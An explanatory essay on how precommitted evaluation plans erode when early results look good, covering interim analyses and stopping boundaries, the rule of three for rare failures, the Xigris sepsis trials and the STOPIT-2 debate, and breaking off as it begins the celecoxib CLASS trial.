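# How precommitted evaluation protocols erode when early results look reassuring

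## What a precommitted evaluation is, and what an early good result can show

A precommitted evaluation protocol is a written plan that an organization fixes before it knows any results. It sets out what the organization will test, for how long, and what result permits release. Drug companies write such plans for clinical trials, and ethics committees and regulators approve them. Software companies write them for new releases, usually less formally, and developers of large AI models have published some in recent years. The plans vary widely in rigour. The organization that wrote a plan can often change it, and it is strongly tempted to do so when the first results look good.

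Erosion means any loosening of such a plan after testing has begun. It takes four forms. Evaluators can shorten the test, as when a restaurant chain plans to try a new oven for six weeks but buys forty after one good week. They can skip a stage, as when a driving instructor waives the night lesson for a pupil who did well by day. They can amend the terms, which in a clinical trial means a formal protocol amendment. A householder who was to pay the roofer after three months without leaks does this by agreeing, in month two, that a damp patch is not a leak. Or they can use older results in place of new ones, as when a garage passes a car's brakes because they passed last year.

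Any of these might be sensible, and the instructor may well be right about the pupil. "Erosion" describes what happened to the plan and doesn't imply that the decision was bad. But in all four cases, the release rests on less evidence than the organization had said it would need.

### Why fix the plan first

The people who judge a test's results often want the product released. They have spent years on it and may believe, sometimes correctly, that delay hurts patients or customers. A trial involves dozens of small choices, such as which outcome counts as the main one and which groups of patients to analyse separately. Even an honest person who makes these choices after seeing the results will tend to find good reasons for the ones that favour the product. A textbook chapter, *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, gives this as the reason for settling them in the protocol, before the results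 can influence them. How long to keep testing is another such choice, and probably the most easily influenced, because deciding that the evidence is sufficient is always partly a matter of judgement.

Doctors were slow to write down rules for stopping trials early. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reported a survey of 40 cancer trials. Investigators had specified the number of patients in advance in 34 trials and had analysed results along the way in 33 trials. Of the 38 that answered a question about rules for stopping early, 22 had none. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, still described stopping guidelines as often vague or missing from trial protocols.

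Pocock also described how doctors running a trial can react when early results seem to favor one treatment. Some drop out because they think the question is settled. Others carry on half-heartedly, take patients off the apparently worse treatment too soon, or even interfere with the random allocation. These reactions are the reason for keeping interim results secret from everyone except a data monitoring committee, an independent group that advises whether to continue the trial.

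However, if nobody may look at the results until the end and the new treatment is much better, patients in the comparison group keep getting the worse one for months after the data could have settled the matter. So most large trials schedule at least one interim analysis, a look at the results before the planned end. But looking early creates statistical problems.

### Looking more than once

Researchers usually judge a difference between two treatments by its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if the treatments were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, so a researcher who tests once, at the end, will declare a difference between two equally good treatments 5% of the time. A researcher who tests repeatedly as the data come in, and stops the first time p falls below 0.05, will make this mistake more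 often, because each test is another chance to get a low p-value by luck.

In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated how much repeated looks at accumulating data raise the false-positive rate. With five evenly spaced looks, a 5% rate grows to about 14%. Their mathematics was hard for doctors to follow, and *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits a two-page note that McPherson published in 1974 with making the problem widely understood. Pocock's table gives rates of 8% for two looks, 19% for ten, 32% for fifty and 53% for a thousand. With no limit on the number of looks, the rate reaches 100%, so a significant result will eventually appear even when there is no real effect.

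With five separate experiments, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 14% here. The chance is lower in a single trial because each look includes all the data from the one before, so the results tend to agree. For the same reason, the standard corrections for multiple tests are stricter than they need to be here.

In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of two treatments that each had a true success rate of exactly 30%. A fifth of the way through, the difference between them was statistically significant. At about 40% of the planned size, with 143 patients in each group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other had 29, for a p-value of 0.042. The difference had not been significant with 142 patients in each group. By the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 patients,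 but because the groups were much larger, it had shrunk from 11 percentage points to 4.5, and the p-value was 0.212.

Software A/B tests have the same problem. A company gives randomly chosen users a new version and leaves the others on the old one, and anyone can check the results throughout the day. In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, stopping at the first significant difference raised the false-positive rate above 8% when the results were checked twice and to about 11% or more when they were checked four times.

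Some statisticians reject this reasoning. On a Bayesian view, the data support a hypothesis equally well whether the researchers stopped at 200 patients because the plan required it or because they liked the results. The dispute is serious and dates back to the 1950s. But a Bayesian analysis has to start from an estimate of how likely the treatment is to work, and a team that hopes to release the product is badly placed to supply a sceptical one. Early data also cannot show harms that have not yet had time to occur, whichever statistical method the team uses.

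### Stopping boundaries

The repair is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the chances of a false positive across all the looks add up to 5% again. The strength of evidence that an interim analysis must reach before the trial may end is its stopping boundary. Pocock proposed the same threshold every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, in 1979, proposed thresholds that start out extremely strict and relax as the data accumulate. For five looks, *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives these p-values:

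| Look | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.0158 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.0158 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.0158 | 0.0417 |

The rules in both columns hold the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, a trial is very unlikely to stop at the first look, and the final test is almost the same as the ordinary one. Pocock's rule makes early stopping much easier but requires stronger evidence at the final test.

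Pocock's own example shows how repeated looks make the final test harder to pass. He took a real trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and asked what would have happened if the investigators had looked at the data five times. At the first look, tumours had shrunk in 5 of 11 patients on one combination and 3 of 14 on the other, a gap of 24 percentage points. By the third look, the gap had fallen to 2 points. At the end, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients against 23 of 67, a gap of 18 points, with a p-value of about 0.039. That would have been significant in a trial with a single test, but it missed Pocock's threshold of 0.0158, and he called the result "interesting but inconclusive". Under O'Brien and Fleming's final threshold of 0.0417, the same data would have been narrowly significant. Either rule is defensible, but an investigator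 who chose between them after seeing the p-value would be choosing whether the result was significant.

Boundaries also modestly raise the maximum number of patients a trial may need. In the textbook chapter's example, a trial that needs 168 patients with a single test needs up to 200 with five looks under Pocock's rule. But if the treatment works as well as the designers assumed, the trial will often stop sooner, and Pocock calculated that a five-look trial then uses about 30% fewer patients on average than a fixed one. With O'Brien and Fleming's rule, the maximum hardly rises. In the A/B simulations, one interim look under their boundaries raised the largest sample needed from 500 to between 502 and 519.

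These rules originally required researchers to fix the number of looks in advance and space them evenly, which is awkward when a committee can meet only at certain times. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this difficulty with a method called alpha spending (alpha is the symbol for the false-positive rate). Before the trial, the researchers fix how much of the permitted 5% they may have used by the time any given share of the data is in. Each look then gets a threshold that uses only the amount that has become available since the last look. If a look planned for the halfway point happens at 53% instead, the researchers calculate the threshold for 53%.

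The textbook chapter gives figures for a trial with three looks at the data and a total false-positive risk of 2.5%, the usual limit when only a difference in favour of the new treatment counts. Pocock's rule allots 1.10 percentage points of that risk to the first look, 0.79 to the second and 0.60 to the third. O'Brien and Fleming's rule allots 0.03, 0.69 and 1.78. Only the timing of the looks is flexible, and the 2.5% limit is guaranteed only if nobody brings a look forward because the results are rumoured to be good.

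Even with a correct boundary, a trial that stops early because the treatment appeared to work (a truncated trial) will on average exaggerate the treatment's effect, because the trials that stop are disproportionately those whose results were high by chance. The chapter simulates trials of a treatment whose true effect is 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how much patients vary). With ten looks and 15 patients added to each group between looks, a trial can stop at the first look only if the observed effect is at least 0.93, more than two and a half times the true effect. Across all the simulated trials that reached significance, the average estimate was 0.53. Researchers rarely use the methods that exist to correct for this exaggeration.

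### Rare failures

Safety is harder to judge early than effectiveness, because the reassuring result is usually a count of zero, such as no injuries or no crashes. A zero from a small test is weak evidence of safety, and a simple calculation shows how weak.

Suppose that a failure happens with probability p each time someone uses the product. The chance of getting through one use without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the largest p that a clean record has not made implausible, taking 5% as the limit of plausibility:

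(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n uses without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 in n.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought the rule to the attention of surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. Eypasch's team collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, and calculated how high the true rate of these outcomes could still be. Depending on the series, it could have been as high as 0.4% or as high as 12%.

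Take a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than that, a tester needs about 300,000 uses without a failure. Shorter tests do much less:

| Uses without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Chance that a 1-in-100,000 failure stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |

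A product can go through 10,000 uses smoothly and still have a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. The team may feel that it has tested the product thoroughly, but if ten million people then each use it once a day, that failure will happen about a hundred times on the first day.

The amount of testing required can be impractical. The research institute RAND asked whether test-driving could show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), a post to a mailing list on system safety, forwards a passage with the answer. For a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure. This is again the rule of three, 3 divided by the rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

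The rule also makes test results look more reassuring than they should, because it assumes that the uses in the test resemble the uses after release and that someone would notice a failure. Ten thousand runs on the company's own well-kept computers are not independent draws from the machines its customers own.

### Slow harms

More cases will eventually reveal a rare failure. Some harms do not depend on the number of cases at all. In an order to airlines, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), warned that a Boeing 787 left powered on for 248 days without a break could lose all its alternating-current electrical power, and with it possibly control of the aircraft. A counter in the software of the generator control units would overflow, and the units would all go into a failsafe mode at the same moment. (A counter that ticks a hundred times a second takes about 248 days to pass 2³¹, the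 usual limit for a signed 32-bit number.)

A test of a thousand aircraft, each powered continuously for 100 days, would log 100,000 aircraft-days without this failure, and the rule of three would put the daily risk below 3 in 100,000. That reassurance would be worthless because the rule assumes every day carries the same risk, while here the first 247 days carry no risk of this failure and the 248th carries nearly all of it. Leaving one aircraft on for nine months would have been a better test. Laboratory testing did reveal the fault, according to the notice quoted in HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*. Airlines had to switch the power off at intervals until FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software.

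Drug regulators plan separately for rare harms and slow ones. *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) covers medicines taken long term for conditions that do not threaten life. It is a guideline from ICH, a body that aligns the drug rules of Europe, Japan and the United States. Regulators expect about 1,500 people in all to have taken such a drug before approval, though the guideline states that this will not characterize harms that strike fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. The guideline also sets numbers for how long patients should take the drug. Most side effects first appear within a few months, so 300 to 600 patients should take it for six months. At least 100 should take it for a year, because some serious side effects may appear only later or grow worse with time.

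Adding patients to the short trials cannot make up for a missing year of data. Even with that year, the evidence is limited. If none of the 100 patients suffers a given serious harm, ICH concludes that the true one-year rate of that harm is probably no more than 3%, which is again 3 divided by n. ICH calls the choice of number largely a judgement, and asks for larger or longer studies where animal data or related drugs give reason to expect late harm.

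### Stopping early within the plan

A trial can stop early without breaking its protocol. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial in Brazil in which investigators planned to enrol 690 stroke patients and compare ordinary care with and without a procedure to remove the clot. They planned to check the results after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the patients had completed 90 days of follow-up, with a threshold for each check. At the first check, with 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004, well past the threshold. The monitoring board and the steering committee recommended stopping, and the investigators ended enrolment. By then 221 patients had entered the trial, and once all their results were in, the estimated benefit was almost unchanged.

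The trial stopped according to plan. The investigators had written down the stopping condition before anyone had seen a result, and the result met it. If the same investigators had planned for 690 patients with no interim rule, looked at 174 and stopped because the difference was impressive, they would have had the same data but a much weaker claim, because nobody could say how many other looks would also have led them to stop.

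Ciolino and colleagues advise monitoring boards to treat boundaries as guidelines and to weigh them with everything else they know. A board can continue a trial after the boundary has been crossed, perhaps to learn more about side effects, without raising the false-positive rate, but stopping before the boundary is reached because the results look promising does raise it.

A plan can be weak even if investigators keep to it, and the Brazilian investigators had chosen a lenient stopping boundary. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds, which require a p-value of about 0.001 even with 40% of the data in, would have kept the trial going. The boundary also covered only benefit, not harm. If none of the roughly 110 patients assigned to the procedure had a particular complication, its true rate could still be nearly 3 in 100. With the planned 345 patients, that upper limit would have been below 1 in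 100.

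## The sepsis drug Xigris: a trial amended midway and stopped early

The Brazilian stroke trial stopped early under its own rule, and its result held up once the last patients' data came in. PROWESS, a trial of a drug for severe sepsis, also stopped early under its own rule. Regulators approved the drug largely because of that one trial, and doctors used it for ten years before a trial of about the same size found no benefit.

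Sepsis is a harmful whole-body reaction to infection. In severe sepsis, organs such as the lungs or kidneys start to fail. *Efficacy and Safety of Recombinant Human Activated Protein C for Severe Sepsis* (Bernard, Vincent and colleagues, 2001), the report of the PROWESS trial, put the death rate at 30 to 50%, with at least 225,000 deaths a year in the United States. Protein C, a natural blood protein, restrains clotting and inflammation once the body activates it, and most patients with severe sepsis are short of it. The drug company Eli Lilly made the activated form in cultured cells and later sold it as Xigris. In a first trial with 131 patients, the drug lowered blood markers of clotting and inflammation, but the trial was too small to show whether it saved lives. Other companies' sepsis drugs had been failing at this stage for most of a decade.

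### The plan and the changes

Lilly planned to enrol 2,280 patients. Half would receive the drug through a drip for 96 hours and half a placebo, and the main outcome would be deaths from any cause within 28 days. Patients, doctors and company staff would not know who was getting which. An independent monitoring board would look at the results after 760 and 1,520 patients. The plan set a strict O'Brien–Fleming boundary in advance for how large a difference would justify stopping. The first patients entered in July 1998.

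In June 1999 Lilly sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an amendment to the protocol. Under the original, doctors were to exclude patients who would probably die of another illness within 28 days. FDA's *Clinical Review* describes how the amendment made this more specific by excluding people with certain transplants, people on the point of death and people whose families did not want aggressive treatment. Doctors also now needed the coordinating centre's approval to enrol a patient with cancer that had spread. Lilly demoted one of the trial's two main objectives, which was to show a benefit in patients with protein C deficiency, and changed the statistical adjustments in the main analysis. In August 1999 it began supplying drug from a new manufacturing process.

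Lilly introduced the amendment before the board first looked at the results, so encouraging results did not prompt these changes. Some of its provisions made the trial more rigorous, such as one that had outside statisticians prepare the interim reports. But from then on, the trial was testing a drug made by a new process in a somewhat different group of patients.

In June 2000 the board reviewed results for 1,520 patients and found the difference in deaths had passed the preset limit. Lilly halted recruitment on the board's recommendation, as BioCentury's *Lilly's sepsis success* reported at the time. By then 1,690 patients had received the drug or the placebo, about three quarters of the planned number. The table gives their deaths, with figures from the FDA's review for the periods before and after the amendment. The relative risk is the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate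 on placebo, so a figure below 1 favours the drug.

| Patients | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on the drug | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the amendment (720) | 109 of 360 (30%) | 102 of 360 (28%) | 0.94 |
| After the amendment (970) | 150 of 480 (31%) | 108 of 490 (22%) | 0.71 |
| Whole trial (1,690) | 259 of 840 (30.8%) | 210 of 850 (24.7%) | 0.80 |

The p-value for the whole trial was 0.005. Bernard and colleagues calculated that the drug would save one life for every 16 patients treated and cause one extra serious bleed for every 66. They did not mention the amendment in the main text of their paper.

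### Looking for an explanation

Nearly all the benefit came from the second half of the trial, and the FDA's reviewers considered possible reasons. An obvious suspicion was that Lilly had excluded patients the drug did not help. BioCentury's *FDA questions on Lilly's Xigris* stated as fact that the new entry criteria had led to dramatically better results.

By the reviewers' figures, however, leaving out the early patients who would have failed the new criteria makes the drug look slightly worse in the first half of the trial. There were 81 such patients among the first 720. Of those 81, 34% died on the drug and 43% on placebo, compared with 28% and 29% of the other 639. Patients with serious long-standing illness, whom the amendment tended to keep out, also seemed to gain the most from the drug. Of these patients, 47 of 169 died on the drug and 83 of 176 on placebo. The altered analysis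 did not produce the trial's result either, since the p-value under the original version would have been 0.0085.

The other explanations were little stronger. Laboratory tests found no difference between the old and new batches of the drug, though FDA could not rule one out because the molecule is so complex. Twenty hospitals where the drug had done badly left the trial before the amendment, and 45 where it did well joined afterwards. But all of these hospitals enrolled few patients, and the twenty had closed before anyone analysed the results by treatment. The remaining explanation was chance. If the drug had worked equally well throughout, a difference at least this large between the two halves of the trial would still occur about one time in twelve (p = 0.08).

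The reviewers also looked at where the survivors were after 28 days. The death rate was 6 percentage points lower in the drug group, but the share of patients who had left hospital was only 1 point higher. The share still in hospital was 5 points higher, with half of these extra patients in intensive care, and nobody knew how many of them would survive. The reviewers warned that the 28-day figure might overstate the benefit, but they still judged the drug effective.

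### The vote and the approval

In October 2001 the FDA consulted its Anti-Infective Drugs Advisory Committee (AIDAC), a panel of outside advisers. The FDA's *Questions for AIDAC* asked about the changed entry criteria, bleeding, and whether adult results could justify use in children. Much of the document concerned less severely ill patients. In the quarter of patients with the mildest disease, 15% of those given the drug had died, compared with 12% of those given placebo. Doctors in the trial had also attributed four deaths from bleeding to the drug and none to the placebo.

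The committee split 10–10. BioCentury's *FDA panel split on Xigris* reported that several votes were ambiguous and that only eight of those in favour were firm. Murray Wittner of Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who voted against, objected to changing the drug and the patient criteria mid-trial. Pink Sheet's *Xigris Cmte. Invokes History Of Sepsis Failures; "Do It Right," Chair Says* reported that the committee's chair, Barth Reller of Duke University, urged the FDA and Lilly not to miss the chance to show unequivocally that a sepsis drug worked.

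The FDA approved Xigris five weeks later, on 21 November 2001. The approval record, *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)*, limits the drug's use to adults with severe sepsis and a high risk of death. This restriction rested on a subgroup analysis of a single trial, so it was a hypothesis that needed testing. The FDA also asked Lilly for new trials in less severely ill adults and in children.

### Three more trials

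Lilly planned to enrol more than 11,000 adults at lower risk of death in the first of these, called ADDRESS. In February 2004, after an interim analysis of 1,500 patients, the trial's monitoring committee advised Lilly to stop it because it was unlikely to show a benefit, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). By then 2,640 patients had enrolled, and 18.5% of those on the drug died, compared with 17.0% of those on placebo. The trial in children, with 477 patients, ended early for the same reason, with death rates of 17.2% on the drug and 17.5% on placebo.

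The FDA had never approved the drug for these patients, and its supporters could say so in its defense. But ADDRESS had also enrolled some adults at higher risk, and *Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) notes that they did not appear to benefit either. European regulators had approved Xigris on condition that they review it every year, and in 2007 they decided there was enough doubt to require another placebo-controlled trial.

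That trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, ran from March 2008 to August 2011 in patients whose blood pressure had collapsed and who needed drugs to keep it up. The investigators planned for 1,500 patients. That number would be too small if fewer patients died than expected, so the protocol required them to enlarge the trial if mortality among the first 750, in both groups together, was below 30%. It was 27.6%, and they raised the target to 1,696. They had written down the condition for this midway change beforehand, and it did not depend on which group was doing better.

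After 28 days, 223 of 846 patients on the drug had died (26.4%), against 202 of 834 on placebo (24.2%). The relative risk was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.28. After 90 days, the death rates were 34.1% on the drug and 32.7% on placebo. Lilly withdrew Xigris worldwide in October 2011, and BioCentury's *Xigris drotrecogin alfa* attributed the withdrawal to these results.

### What went wrong

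Lilly set a strict stopping rule for PROWESS in advance, and the board followed it at a scheduled interim analysis, so the error must have had another source.

PROWESS-SHOCK did not reproduce the 9-point advantage from the second half of PROWESS. It should have found a large benefit if the amendment or the new manufacturing process had made the drug work. As in the second half of PROWESS, investigators excluded patients with other illnesses likely to kill them, a coordinating centre confirmed that each patient qualified, and the drug presumably came from the new process.

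Differences between the patients are harder to dismiss. The sicker patients seemed to benefit most in PROWESS, and PROWESS-SHOCK was designed to enrol sick patients, 84% of whom had three or more failing organs. But only 24% of its placebo group died, while the investigators had expected 35%. Perhaps ordinary care had improved over the decade, or the two trials' patients differed in ways that the entry criteria did not capture. Xigris may have helped the patients of 1999 but been unable to help those of 2010. However, PROWESS-SHOCK also found no benefit in the subgroup with the highest severity scores, and ADDRESS had already found none in less severely ill patients.

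Chance is the simplest explanation, though a p-value of 0.005 seems to make it unlikely. How unlikely depends on what share of sepsis drugs work. Suppose that one in twenty does, and that companies test a thousand of them in trials like PROWESS. Of the 50 that work, about half would produce a result this strong. Of the 950 that don't, a quarter of one percent, or two or three drugs, would produce one in the drug's favour. So about one in eleven of these results would be false. This is unlikely in any given case but not astonishing, and it is easier to believe if the drug had a small real effect that luck magnified. PROWESS-SHOCK does not rule out a small effect, because the lower end of its confidence interval corresponds to an 8% reduction in deaths.

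Finishing the trial, with all 2,280 patients, would not have revealed that the drug didn't work. Another 590 patients were due to enter. If they had died at the rates later seen in PROWESS-SHOCK, the benefit over the whole trial would have shrunk from 6 percentage points to about 4, with a p-value of roughly 0.035, which would probably still have counted as significant. Lilly would have had a weaker case, though, and the evenly split committee might have voted against approval.

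The bigger weakness was the heavy reliance on one trial. A stopping rule can't show whether a result will recur with other patients, and the two halves of this trial had already produced conflicting results. A second trial would have tested this, but approval made one harder to run, because doctors are reluctant to give a placebo when an approved drug is available. The advisory committee had worried about this in 2001. PROWESS-SHOCK enrolled its first patient more than six years later.

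### How typical was PROWESS?

PROWESS had better methods than most trials that stop early. It had enrolled 74% of its planned patients and recorded 469 deaths when it stopped. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (2005) surveyed 143 such trials. On average they had enrolled 63% of their planned patients, and half had recorded 66 or fewer of the events, such as deaths or heart attacks, that led to the stop. The median relative risk was 0.53, so the typical treatment appeared to cut the risk almost in half, which the survey called implausible. In 48 of the trials, the investigators did not report whether they had used a stopping rule.

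The same research group then ran STOPIT-2, which compared truncated trials, meaning those stopped early, with completed trials by other investigators on the same questions. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) reported the results in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*. They collected truncated trials and searched for systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question. Specialists who could not see the results then judged which of the other trials were similar enough to compare. This left 91 truncated trials and 424 completed ones, on 63 questions.

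For each question, the team divided the relative risk in the truncated trials by the relative risk in the completed ones, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the two matched. The average ratio was 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. Suppose a disease kills 100 of every 1,000 untreated patients, and the completed trials show that a treatment reduces this to 80, a relative risk of 0.8. The truncated trials would on average show a relative risk of 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.57, which is 57 deaths. The treatment would appear to save 43 lives per thousand patients instead of 20. A treatment that did nothing in the completed trials would appear to prevent 29% of deaths. PROWESS fits this pattern closely, since dividing its relative risk of 0.80 by the 1.09 of PROWESS-SHOCK gives 0.73.

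On 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit. Some of those treatments may still work. On one question, the only completed trial had 37 patients, and its estimate was fairly favourable (0.67) but far too imprecise to be significant. The evidence against a benefit is stronger in other cases. In one, a single truncated trial of 100 patients gave a relative risk of 0.47, while ten completed trials with 1,083 patients gave 0.98.

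The gap was much larger in truncated trials with fewer events. The ratio was 0.37 for those with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more. After accounting for this, Bassler and colleagues found that using a formal stopping rule had no detectable effect on the gap. They concluded that having a rule is not enough and that the rule should also require a large number of events.

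### The statisticians' objections

Several groups of statisticians wrote to the journal that the comparison was unsound. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, likened it to a trial in which researchers wait to see how patients fare, then count those who did well as treated and those who did badly as untreated. Trials stop early because their results are high, so sorting them by whether they stopped early partly sorts them by result.

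A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Six trials test a drug whose true relative risk is 0.8. By chance, their results are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The two trials with the best results stop early and average 0.65, while the other four average 0.875. The ratio of these averages is 0.74, close to what STOPIT-2 found, even though all six results together average exactly 0.8.

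Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes based their objection on this last point. (Wittes had served on the PROWESS monitoring board.) In their view, bias is a property of a procedure, not of a subset of results picked out afterwards, and one surprisingly high result should be averaged with the others. Leaving out trials that were stopped early would bias the average, because only the less favourable results would remain.

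But the example works only if the four completed trials would also have stopped had their results been good enough. If a trial has no provision for stopping early, its lucky results stay in the completed group and that group's average is sound. In STOPIT-2, only 55 of the 424 completed trials reported a planned stopping rule. Others may have had one without reporting it, so the objection has some merit, but it probably does not explain most of the gap. Gordon Guyatt, Dirk Bassler and Victor Montori, replying for the STOPIT-2 group, also cited their second comparison, between the truncated trials and all trials, including the truncated ones. Goodman's group recommended this kind of average, and the ratio was still 0.85. The true exaggeration is probably somewhere between the two figures.

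The critics were largely right about combined evidence, and the STOPIT-2 group later said so. In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013) accepted that pooling all trials overstates the benefit only trivially on average, provided the trials use proper stopping rules. But they listed conditions under which this does not hold. The truncated trial may come first, with few others after it. Journals may publish disappointing results slowly or never. The early success may also have a "freezing" effect, so that nobody runs the trial that would have corrected it.

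Xigris illustrates both positions. In PROWESS and PROWESS-SHOCK combined, 25.5% of patients on the drug died, compared with 27.5% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce (p is about 0.19). Adding the deaths together is crude, but it gives a more sensible summary of the evidence in 2012 than either trial alone. But from 2001 until PROWESS-SHOCK reported, there was no second placebo-controlled trial designed for the high-risk patients the drug was approved to treat, so doctors had nothing to average with PROWESS.

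### The case for stopping

The ethical argument for stopping doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. In June 2000 the PROWESS board had evidence that the drug prevented about 6 deaths in every 100 patients. About 295 of the 590 patients still to be enrolled would have received a placebo. If the estimate was right, continuing the trial to get a more precise figure would have led to about 18 preventable deaths among them, and patients outside the trial would have waited longer for the drug.

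Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming defended early stopping on these grounds. They agreed that truncated trials tend to overestimate treatment effects, but they considered this a modest problem that statisticians can correct, not a reason to keep assigning patients to a worse treatment when lives are at stake. Where a delay would not cause deaths or irreversible harm and long-term data matter, they accepted very strict stopping boundaries or none. Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney cited a trial that few people would want to have made longer. It compared radiotherapy plus chemotherapy with radiotherapy alone for cancer of the oesophagus, and stopped after 90 patients, with 30% of those on the combined treatment alive after three years and none of those on radiotherapy alone.

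Bassler and colleagues answered that monitoring boards also have a duty to future patients, who may number in the hundreds of thousands and need accurate figures to weigh benefits against harms. In their reply to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori called early stopping ethically problematic when a treatment has important harms and the trial has recorded fewer than about 500 events. PROWESS was a borderline case by that standard, because Xigris caused bleeding and the board probably had data on a little over 400 deaths.

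The board had to decide only whether to keep giving patients a placebo in this trial. The FDA had to decide whether one stopped trial was enough for approval. Requiring a second trial first would have raised the same difficulty, since half of its patients would have gone without a drug that appeared to save one life for every sixteen patients treated. Even so, half of the FDA's advisers were unwilling to approve Xigris on the evidence they had. By 2008 the doubts had grown enough for ethics boards to approve a new trial with a placebo group, and 208 hospitals and clinics enrolled patients.

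## The arthritis drug celecoxib: six months reported from a longer trial

Patients in the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS) took their drugs for up to 15 months, but the main published report covered only the first six. Readers of that report had no warning of this, whereas readers of the Xigris report could see that the trial had stopped early.

Ibuprofen, diclofenac and similar painkillers (nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, or NSAIDs) block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, and blocking it is thought to be why 1 to 2% of users a year develop an ulcer that bleeds, perforates or obstructs the stomach. Celecoxib, sold as Celebrex, mainly blocks COX-2, so its maker, G.D. Searle, expected it to be gentler on the stomach. The FDA had approved it for arthritis but kept the usual ulcer warning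 on the label, because no long trial had compared how often celecoxib and other NSAIDs caused serious ulcers. Searle ran the CLASS trial to get that warning changed.

### The plan

Witter (2000), in *Celebrex Capsules (Celecoxib) NDA 20-998/S-009 Medical Officer Review*, assessed the trial for the FDA. Searle had written two protocols in 1998 and planned to analyse them together. One compared celecoxib with ibuprofen for up to 65 weeks, and the other with diclofenac for up to 52. The main outcome was ulcer complications (bleeding, perforation or obstruction). Every patient was to have the chance of at least 26 weeks' treatment, and the trial would continue until there were 20 complications in each protocol or 45 across both. Patients on celecoxib took two to four times the recommended dose, while the others took ordinary doses, which made this a hard test for celecoxib.

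Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, explain that the follow-up was long because COX-2 also helps ulcers heal, and the FDA was concerned that a drug blocking it might cause complications later on, without warning symptoms. Under the protocol, Searle could claim an advantage over either of the two comparison drugs only if celecoxib had significantly fewer ulcer complications than both drugs combined, and then significantly fewer than that drug alone.

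Searle changed the protocols several times during the trial. In July 1999, for example, it extended the ibuprofen comparison by up to three months because too few complications had occurred. By late November, 36 qualifying complications had occurred, 17 in one protocol and 19 in the other, and new ones had almost stopped. After consulting its oversight committees and the FDA, Searle ended the trial before it had reached either target. This departure from the plan was fairly innocent, because the committees knew how many complications there had been but not which drugs the patients were taking.

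### Six months and the whole trial

*Gastrointestinal Toxicity With Celecoxib vs Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs* appeared in the medical journal JAMA in September 2000. Silverstein, Faich and colleagues reported outcomes for "the 6-month treatment period". They mentioned that clinic visits continued every 13 weeks after that, but reported no ulcer results from those visits. They concluded that celecoxib caused fewer symptomatic ulcers and ulcer complications combined than the comparison drugs. The authors included company staff, the data safety monitoring board and the committee that had judged the ulcer cases.

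Searle had sent the FDA the results of the whole trial three months earlier. *Pharmacia/Pfizer Celebrex*, a short notice of the submission in the trade publication The Pink Sheet, had even reported the main finding, that there was no significant difference in serious complications. The table gives Witter's figures, which exclude six complications that fell outside time limits set before anyone knew the treatment groups, such as those that began within two days of the first dose.

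| Outcome | Celecoxib (3,987 patients) | Diclofenac (1,996) | Ibuprofen (1,985) | p-value, celecoxib against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
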